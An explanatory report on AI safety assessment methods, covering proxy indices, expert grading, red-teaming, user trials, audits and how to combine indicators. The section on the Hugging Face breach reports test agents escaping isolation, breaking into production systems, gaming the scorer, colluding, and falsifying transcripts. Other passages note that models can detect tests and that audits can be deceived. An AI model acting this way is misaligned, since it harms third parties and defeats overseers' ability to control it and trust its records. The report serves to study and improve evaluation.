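# Cheap proxy indicators and direct inspection in assessing AI safety and other hard-to-measure qualities

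## What proxy indicators and direct inspection are

Some qualities take a lot of work to judge well. To find out whether an AI system is safe, or whether a hospital looks after its patients properly, someone competent has to spend days examining it. Assessors who cannot do that for every case use easier measurements that they expect to correlate with the quality they care about. Doctors, examiners and economists have long done the same.

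Suppose an assessor is responsible for 400 AI systems but has the budget for expert inspection of only 100. For all 400, the assessor already has some inexpensive information, consisting of a score on an automated safety test, a count of user complaints, and a record of whether the developer publishes its own test results. The assessor must use this information to choose which 100 systems to inspect, decide what to report about the other 300, and work out whether to reduce or stop inspections in later years.

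Each of those figures is a *proxy indicator*, an easy measurement that people use because they expect it to vary with a quality that is harder to observe. The share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses in an automated test is a proxy indicator of its safety. Doctors use body mass index in place of body-fat percentage because it needs only a scale and a tape measure rather than a scan. A proxy can mislead when it doesn't vary with the quality as expected. A muscular athlete can have a high body mass index and little fat, and a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request as worded in the test but comply when a user rephrases it.

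A *composite index* combines several proxy indicators into one score by a fixed rule, often a weighted sum. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) define composite examination scores as weighted sums. For example, a school might count coursework for 40% of a grade and the final exam for 60%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a composite index, its Intelligence Index, to measure AI capability rather than safety. The fifth version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

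*Direct inspection* means examining the quality itself, or behaviour that constitutes it, using people or procedures able to judge it. Hospital inspectors do this when they watch a ward at work and read patient records. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard expected of human work. This takes more effort than running a benchmark, which is a standardised test of AI models. Hong and colleagues think the effort is worthwhile because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

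The *inspected sample* is the set of cases that have both an index score and a direct inspection result. An assessor has to use these cases to find out how good the index is.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it or a different grader scores it. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, names three things that may change between repetitions: the occasion, the edition of the test and the person scoring it. An assessor can check the reliability of an automated safety test by rewording its questions and seeing whether the scores stay similar. Direct inspection also needs a reliability check, since two experts may grade the same transcript differently.

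A bathroom scale that shows three kilograms too many every morning is perfectly reliable in the technical sense, which concerns only whether repeating the procedure would give the same answer. *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010) contrasts this with the much broader everyday sense, in which a "reliable" source is normally one that people can trust to be right. The everyday sense makes it easy to miss that, as Lee and Harris state, bias can reduce validity but does not affect reliability.

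*Validity* is how far the evidence supports a particular use of a score. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the standard reference, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The chapter on validity in the 2014 edition calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, and gives the example of a mathematics test whose scores a school may use in three ways, each based on a different claim: to place a pupil in a programme, on the claim that the pupil will benefit from it; to award a diploma, on the claim that the pupil has mastered the curriculum; or to inform a college's admissions decision, on the claim that the pupil is likely to cope with college work. Good evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two.

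The same thing happens with AI scores. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Jaeho Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable led on the software engineering part of that index, 167 to 164. The overall score is a reasonable guide to general capability but a poor way to choose between those two models for programming.

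Testers used to define validity differently. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. On that view, a high correlation would be all an assessor needs. On the later view, which Kane developed in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, assessors write down every step of the argument from the score to the decision, then test whether each step is plausible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this view to machine learning and adds that researchers must narrow their conclusions to what the evidence supports. Some measurement theorists still object that the modern definition confuses what a score means with what people do with it. They would use "validity" only for whether differences in the quality cause differences in the scores.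 Their objection to the word is fair, but an assessor who has to make a decision needs evidence about the use under either definition.

The *Validity* chapter also distinguishes two ways a test can fail to measure the intended quality. First, it may leave out part of the quality. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises this worry about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A benchmark of "tool use" may count only whether the agent's calls to other programs succeed, because that is easy to score automatically. Second, a test's scores may depend on something irrelevant, such as reading speed in a mathematics exam. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about a fifth required answers in a fixed format that can itself be hard for models, so a model could lose marks for formatting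 on a test of reasoning.

### Degrees of directness

Inspection can be more or less direct. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. A multiple-choice exam costs almost nothing and tests whether the model has the facts. A simulated consultation, with a second AI model playing the patient, tests it in conversation. A more direct method is to have doctors grade the chatbot's consultations with real people. Records of patients who came to harm after following the advice are the most direct evidence, but they exist only after the harm has happened, and tracing an injury back to a piece of advice is difficult. An assessor who must decide before release therefore usually has to rely on graded consultations instead.

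Most AI tests are closer to proxy indicators than to direct inspection. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used tasks that the researchers had invented, at least in part, and 37% used representative tasks such as exam-style questions.

How much the step matters is visible in a randomised study with the same lead author, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three chatbots of 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) then faced tests of increasing realism:

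| Test | Right course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| AI-simulated patient consulting the model | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Member of the public consulting the model | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

The models also typically scored above 60% on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. But when the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to one of the three chatbots or a control group, the chatbot users did no better than the controls, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Some chatbot users left out symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but did not adopt it. An exam could not reveal either failure. Even this study was not the most direct test possible, because the participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. Newer models would do better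 on the exam, but it would take another trial to find out whether their users would also do better.

Expert grading of real work can be similarly sobering. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI repeated its staff-work tests on six models in November 2026, none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

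### Correlation and the regression line

Assessors mostly use three statistics to compare an index with inspection results. Five invented AI systems can show how these statistics work. Each system has an index score, *x*, and an inspection score, *y*, both out of 100, with higher scores meaning safer.

| System | Index score *x* | Inspection score *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 32 |
| B | 60 | 37 |
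| C | 70 | 36 |
| D | 80 | 39 |
| E | 90 | 56 |

The *Pearson correlation*, *r*, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). With x̄ and ȳ for the two averages and Σ for a sum over all the systems:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The average is 70 on the index and 40 on inspection. System A is 20 below average on the index and 8 below on inspection, so it adds (−20) × (−8) = 160 to the numerator. The five contributions are 160, 30, 0, −10 and 320, which add up to 500. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,000 for the index and 346 for inspection, so r = 500 / √(1,000 × 346), or about 0.85.

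The *Spearman rank correlation*, ρ, ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the two orderings. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When no two systems tie, there is a shortcut, with *d* for the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* for the number of systems:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The index and the inspectors' scores give the same order, except that B and C are swapped. Those two systems each have a rank difference of 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. If the inspectors had given system E 96 points instead of 56, ρ would stay at 0.90 because E would still rank first. The Pearson correlation would fall to 0.76 because the plotted points would lie further from a straight line.

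A *regression line* turns an index score into a predicted inspection score. It has the form ŷ = a + bx, where ŷ is the prediction, and the standard method picks the line that makes the squared prediction errors add up to as little as possible:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²  and  a = ȳ − b x̄

In the example, b = 500/1,000 = 0.5 and a = 40 − 0.5 × 70 = 5. For every ten additional points on the index, the line predicts five additional points from the inspectors. It predicts an inspection score of 45 for system D, whose actual score is 39.

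The index averages 30 points higher than the inspectors' scores, but this gap does not affect either correlation. Raising every index score by another 5 points would leave *r* and ρ unchanged. The regression line accounts for the gap through *a*.

In the medical study, Bean and colleagues fitted such lines to see whether results with simulated patients predicted results with real people. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition. These estimates are rough, with margins of 0.25 to 0.51 either way, because each line is based on only ten scenarios. Still, a developer could learn little from a simulation with slopes like these about which scenarios real users will find difficult.

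### Screening, estimation and replacement

The assessor of the 400 systems could put one index to three different uses, and each needs its own evidence.

*Screening* means using the index to decide which cases to inspect and which to clear without inspection. The medical term is triage. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, give the example of the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist for injured ankles. Patients who test negative on it do not need an X-ray. A screening test may be less accurate than the inspection it precedes. The assessor has to know how many unsafe cases the test misses, which depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of truly unsafe cases that it flags. Its *specificity*, the share of truly safe cases that it clears, determines how much inspection it saves. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity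 Is Constrained*, modelled rapid Covid tests ahead of scarce laboratory tests and found that screening identified more cases when laboratory capacity was short, especially if the rapid test had high specificity. The assessor with 100 inspections is in a similar position, because every false alarm uses one up.

A screen's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is hard to establish when there are few such cases. In *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD*, the screen flagged all six people whom clinicians went on to diagnose, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 61% to 100%. Bean and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their benchmark review, where a small AI model cut 2,189 papers to 522 before experts read them. They checked the model against human labels on 50 papers and reported an F1 score of 84%, which reflects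 both missed papers and wrongly included ones. Missed papers matter more for a screen, and the F1 score does not show how many there were.

*Estimation* means using a few inspections to correct a figure for the whole population. Suppose a ministry wants to know the average safety of the 400 systems, which average 74 on the index. The regression line from the five invented systems gives 5 + 0.5 × 74 = 42, though five is far too few in practice. The index need not be good at picking out individual systems, because if the assessor inspects enough systems chosen at random, a weak index mainly makes the estimate less precise. Random choice is essential, but screening sends inspectors to the systems that look worst, so an assessor who wants to do both must reserve some inspections for randomly chosen systems.

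A score can be useful for one of these purposes and badly misleading for the other. The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators to test whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard. Its makers also tried an *automatic judge*, an AI model that grades another model's output in place of a human expert. The Decoder's article *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the judge ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. Those scores were good enough for choosing which model to examine first, but estimating how much freelance work AI can do would have required the human grades as well.

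*Replacement* means using the index alone to make the decision, without inspection, and it requires the most evidence. Bossuyt and colleagues want the old and new tests compared against the same reference standard, preferably in the same patients, because accuracy can differ between groups. Magnetic resonance imaging, which was simpler and safer for patients and produced detailed images, replaced an older X-ray technique for spinal cord injuries in most centres. An assessor of AI systems would have to show that the index gives correct results at the level where the decision is made, including for kinds of system that did not exist at the time of the comparison. Stopping inspections also removes the results that would reveal when the index had gone wrong. A regulator that had accepted licensing-exam questions in place of trials with users would probably have passed all three chatbots in the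 medical study.

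## Choosing the direct inspection and checking its reliability

Inspectors of AI systems mainly grade finished work, attack the system to see whether it misbehaves, run trials with users, or go through the developer's internal records. These methods differ greatly in cost, and each misses something.

### Grading finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional.

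An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which cost $86 at median wages. OpenAI collected three answers from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade every answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would cost about $170,000 if each took as long as an expert's first grading of a task.

Graders see only the finished work, so they would give full marks to an agent that opened confidential files without permission while producing an excellent spreadsheet. The tasks are also more clearly specified than real jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval supplies all the relevant information at the start, whereas workers often have to go back and forth with a client to find out what the client wants. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their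 length and left out context.

A clumsy slide and a dangerous mistake also count equally as losses in a win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and they rated roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Anyone using graded work to assess safety should report the share of catastrophic failures separately.

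### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a system do something dangerous or forbidden. One successful attack proves a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Suppose testers make 100 attempts and none works. If those attempts were a random sample of what real attackers would try, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of attacks succeed, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.05. Even a 3% success rate would be alarming in a chatbot with millions of users. Testers also don't choose attacks at random, and an attacker may have more time or know a better trick.

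The conclusion should therefore mention how long the testers had and what they could use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give an example conclusion for a short assessment, in which the testers report that, in three weeks and with only the access that software developers get, they found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues warn that such an assessment can't detect abilities that emerge only with sophisticated prompting.

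The system may also behave differently because it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### Controlled trials with users

A controlled trial, like Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, measures how much a model helps the people who use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over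 eight weeks, and the assessors who judged their success didn't know who had used AI.

Even a trial this size can be too small to detect a large effect. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without. If ten people in the AI group had completed it, twice as many as in the group without AI, the difference would still not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were already available when the results appeared in February 2026.

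Participants' behavior and changes to the model can also distort a trial's results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers may update a model during a trial and that people in the control group may use AI anyway. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using it occasionally. Participants also know whether they have AI help, which may affect how hard they try. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in a much smaller trial, in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers.

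Researchers disagree about what such trials are for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a trial should not pursue statistical power at all, but should produce a rich description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance threshold than usual, 0.005, for new claims about cause and effect. A description can help a developer by explaining why users fail, but an assessor who wants to calibrate an index needs numbers for many systems. The biology trial took eight weeks and produced one comparison, between having a group of models and not having them. Trials like this can check a few important cases, but they can't supply an inspected sample of 100.

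### Audits with access to internal records

An auditor with access to internal records can find out how a company uses and monitors its models, including ones it hasn't released. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and estimate the costs, though they say the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
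| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

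In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest level of audit was achievable immediately and expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year. For the assessor with 400 systems, 100 audits at the lowest level would cost $30–60 million.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about monitoring. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, so an outsider can't tell whether another company started the process and left. If companies with something to hide are more likely to leave, the inspected sample will look safer than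 the industry as a whole.

### How often experts agree

GDPval gives an unusually clear measure of how often experts agree about the same piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same work:

agreement = the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders agree fully if they have the same preference, not at all if they have opposite preferences, and by half if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. Human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on this measure. OpenAI's automated grader, which is built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

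The gap looks bigger after accounting for chance. Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. The experts' agreement rate was 20.8 points above that and the automated grader's was 15.7 points above, about three quarters as far. Fifty per cent is only a rough baseline, because chance agreement rises when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, for example, beat the human professional in 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked the human at random 87.5% of the time would agree in 78% of comparisons, so high agreement about a weak model is poor evidence that the graders are reliable.

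The automated grader also agreed less with the experts about work from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't judge them reliably, sometimes for lack of internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a cheaper option but still recommend human experts.

Experts can disagree without either being careless, since one lawyer may value caution in a memo and another brevity. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has published little about what it did to make graders judge as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features. Clearer instructions might raise agreement, but graders can also agree because they share a bias, such as a weakness for attractive formatting.

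Random disagreements between graders largely cancel out in a model's average over 1,980 comparisons, but they matter a great deal when an assessor has only one or two verdicts on each of 100 systems.

### The ceiling on a correlation

Noise in the inspections makes an index look worse than it is. To see by how much, write a system's index score as x = t + e, where *t* is the average score the system would get over many repetitions and *e* is random error. Write its inspection score in the same way, as y = u + f. Reliability can then be a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems:

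reliability of index = Var(t) / Var(x)  and  reliability of inspection = Var(u) / Var(y)

Var, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two scores' distances from their means, and the Pearson correlation between *x* and *y* is Cov(x, y) / √[Var(x) × Var(y)]. If the two errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(x, y) = Cov(t, u). They do increase the variances, by an amount that depends on the reliabilities. Substituting Var(x) = Var(t) / reliability of index, and the same for *y*, gives:

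observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of index × reliability of inspection)

If the true correlation between an index and an inspection is 0.9, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.62. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.69. An assessor who rejects an index because it correlates at 0.62 with expert judgement may be blaming the index for disagreement among the experts.

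Dividing the observed correlation by the square root reverses the calculation: 0.62 / 0.69 = 0.9. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. It assumes that the errors are independent, and that assumption fails if the same automatic judge helps to produce both scores. A judge that overrates confident answers will raise a smooth-talking system's index score and its inspection score together. The errors then add a second term:

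observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of index × reliability of inspection) + error correlation × √[(1 − reliability of index) × (1 − reliability of inspection)]

Suppose a mediocre index has a true correlation of 0.5 and the same reliabilities as before. With independent errors, the observed correlation would be 0.35. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation rises to 0.49, and the correction raises it to 0.70. The assessor would then think the index much better than it is. Running the judge twice wouldn't reveal the problem, because it could make the same mistake both times.

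### Time, access and the Hugging Face breach

Testers in 2026 often have too little time and access to reduce these errors. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Harder tests also use more computing power, and some need expensive materials. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000–100,000.

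Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on two models, one of them an internal research model not intended for release. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents running on these models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the public internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.

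A flaw in the test contributed to the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible and looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Realistic tools and disabled safeguards made this test more informative than a written exam, but also more dangerous. An assessor planning a test like this needs secure isolation, live monitoring, and someone with the authority to stop it.

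The investigation afterwards was also a direct inspection, and it was difficult. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. They had around 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope and they couldn't query the main model involved. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. To check how complete the records were, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that sent it. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

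There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident. METR says this analysis was often unreliable and missed some of the tampering. If an assessor also used GPT-5.6 Sol to compute a safety index, the index and the investigation could easily share errors, and the correction for attenuation would be misleading.

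### Inspectors, graders and blinding

A developer's own staff know the system best and have the fullest access, but they have an interest in the result. Outside inspectors can have one too. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though it accepted the computing credits, and it says its work depends on good relationships with companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and, from the third level up, to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. If a government made access compulsory, inspectors would be under less pressure to stay on good terms with companies. Whoever employs the inspectors should assign them to systems at random where their expertise allows. Otherwise, if one strict inspector examines all the medical chatbots, those chatbots will look less safe than the rest.

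More graders make an inspection more reliable. If one grader's verdict has reliability *R*, the average of *k* graders with independent errors has reliability:

kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

As a rough illustration, GDPval's 70.8% agreement would correspond to a reliability of about 0.42 for one verdict if there were no ties and each side won half the time. Three graders would raise it to 0.68 and nine to 0.87. The first extra graders help most, and each one leaves less money for inspecting other systems.

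A reasonable compromise is to use one grader for most systems and two for a random subset, so that the assessor can estimate reliability. The subset shouldn't be tiny. With 25 systems graded twice, an estimated reliability of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.62 over that range gives values from 0.75 to 1.17, and a correlation can't exceed 1. An assessor with such an imprecise estimate should also report the uncorrected correlation.

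Graders shouldn't see the index score before they give their verdict. A grader who knows that a system scored 95 may read an ambiguous answer generously, and the index's errors then affect the inspection, just as they do with a shared judge. Hiding the score isn't always enough, because graders may recognize the system. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but graders could still guess the model from its style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Once the inspectors have recorded their verdicts, the assessor can show them the index score and ask them to investigate large discrepancies. Calibration should use the original verdicts.

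## Building a composite index from cheap indicators

The assessor also has to turn the inexpensive information about all 400 systems into one score for each. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's research centre. It deals with indices that compare countries, but most of its steps suit AI systems too. The assessor lists the parts of the quality, finds indicators for each, adjusts them so that a higher value always means more of the quality, puts them on a common scale, weights them and combines them.

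### Deciding what to cover

A chatbot's safety might consist of refusing to help with weapons, giving sound medical advice, protecting private data and staying within its permissions when it uses other software. It's best to list these parts before looking for indicators, because otherwise the index will contain whichever indicators are easy to get. A part with no indicator should stay on the list as a known gap.

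A composite index of AI safety benchmarks is likely to have large gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only predefined risks, for example with a fixed set of prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Adding ten more benchmarks of the most common type will therefore add little to the index's coverage.

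The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail, so a rude joke may count as much as instructions for making a poison. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by the share of real requests that fall into it. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common in a collection of real conversations. The estimated failure rates are therefore about 1 per 100,000 requests of all kinds for self-harm and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content. (The paper gives 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't match its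 own formula.) These estimates leave out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do far more damage than many explicit stories.

### Direction and scale

Every indicator in the index should rise as safety rises, so the assessor reverses the sign of a complaint count. The sign is harder to choose for refusals, because a model should refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones. HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran these and six other safety benchmarks on up to 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the two scores cancels out some of the differences between models.

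Reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard removes the conflict statistically. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this in a composite of three refusal benchmarks, a 25-question test reproduced the composite's ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the reversed composite measures strictness, so a chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get full marks. An assessor who wants chatbots to be both safe and useful should report separate scores for safety and usefulness.

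The usual way to put indicators on a common scale is to convert each value *x* into a *z-score*:

z = (x − x̄) / s

Here x̄ is the indicator's average over all the systems and *s* is its standard deviation. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above average, whether the indicator is a number of complaints or a percentage.

An extreme value can make the other scores on this scale nearly identical. Suppose five systems receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 complaints per 10,000 users. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is 35, so the first four systems' z-scores range only from −0.54 to −0.46. If the assessor caps the count at 10 before calculating, those four scores range from −0.95 to 0. Capping the z-scores afterwards wouldn't help, because the 90 would already have inflated the average and the standard deviation. The assessor should still flag the system with 90 complaints, because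 it is an obvious candidate for inspection.

Z-scores also only compare the systems with each other, so if all 400 became more dangerous at the same rate, their average z-score would still be zero. To track safety over several years, the assessor should keep using the first year's average and standard deviation.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose three of the 400 systems have these z-scores, with complaints already reversed and publication measured as the share of its safety tests that the developer has made public:

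| System | Safety test | Few complaints | Publication | Equal weights | Weights of 60%, 20%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| R | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, R ranks as the safest and P as the least safe. If the safety test counts for 60%, the order reverses. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, and recommends checking how much the results change under other reasonable choices. Here the assessor could say with some confidence that Q is in the middle, but not whether P is safer than R.

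**Equal weights**, the most common choice, treat every indicator as equally important and can count the same thing several times. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues test refusal of harmful requests, so a plain average would mostly measure refusal. But highly correlated indicators aren't necessarily duplicates. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 but might still measure different things.

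**Expert weights** depend on the experts knowing how much each part matters and being able to agree on it. A panel might divide 100 points among the indicators. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a related approach, which weights each ability according to how often a profession's tasks require it. Weighting by frequency makes sense for capability, but in a safety index it would give almost no weight to rare disasters.

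Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of indicators that varies most across systems. An assessor who uses this sum as an index assumes that it measures the quality of interest. Suppose two refusal tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and zero correlation with a test of whether an AI agent leaks passwords. The first principal component gives the two refusal tests equal weights and the password test a weight of zero, even if a leaked password would do the most harm.

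**Regression on inspected cases** extends the line from the first section to several indicators:

ŷ = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The method chooses the weights *b* that best predict the inspectors' scores. It's the only method here that uses inspection results, but it assumes that the relationship between indicators and scores in the inspected sample also holds for other systems. It also needs many more inspected systems than indicators. With 100 inspections and 40 indicators, some weights would mostly reflect chance. Two indicators that nearly duplicate each other might get weights with opposite signs.

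### Safety scores that track capability

An index of safety benchmarks may largely measure how capable a model is. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran a principal component analysis on 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They used the first component, which captured 71% of the variation, as a score for general capability. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after orienting the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

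| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in simulated decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
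| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The larger model might also contain more knowledge about biological weapons.

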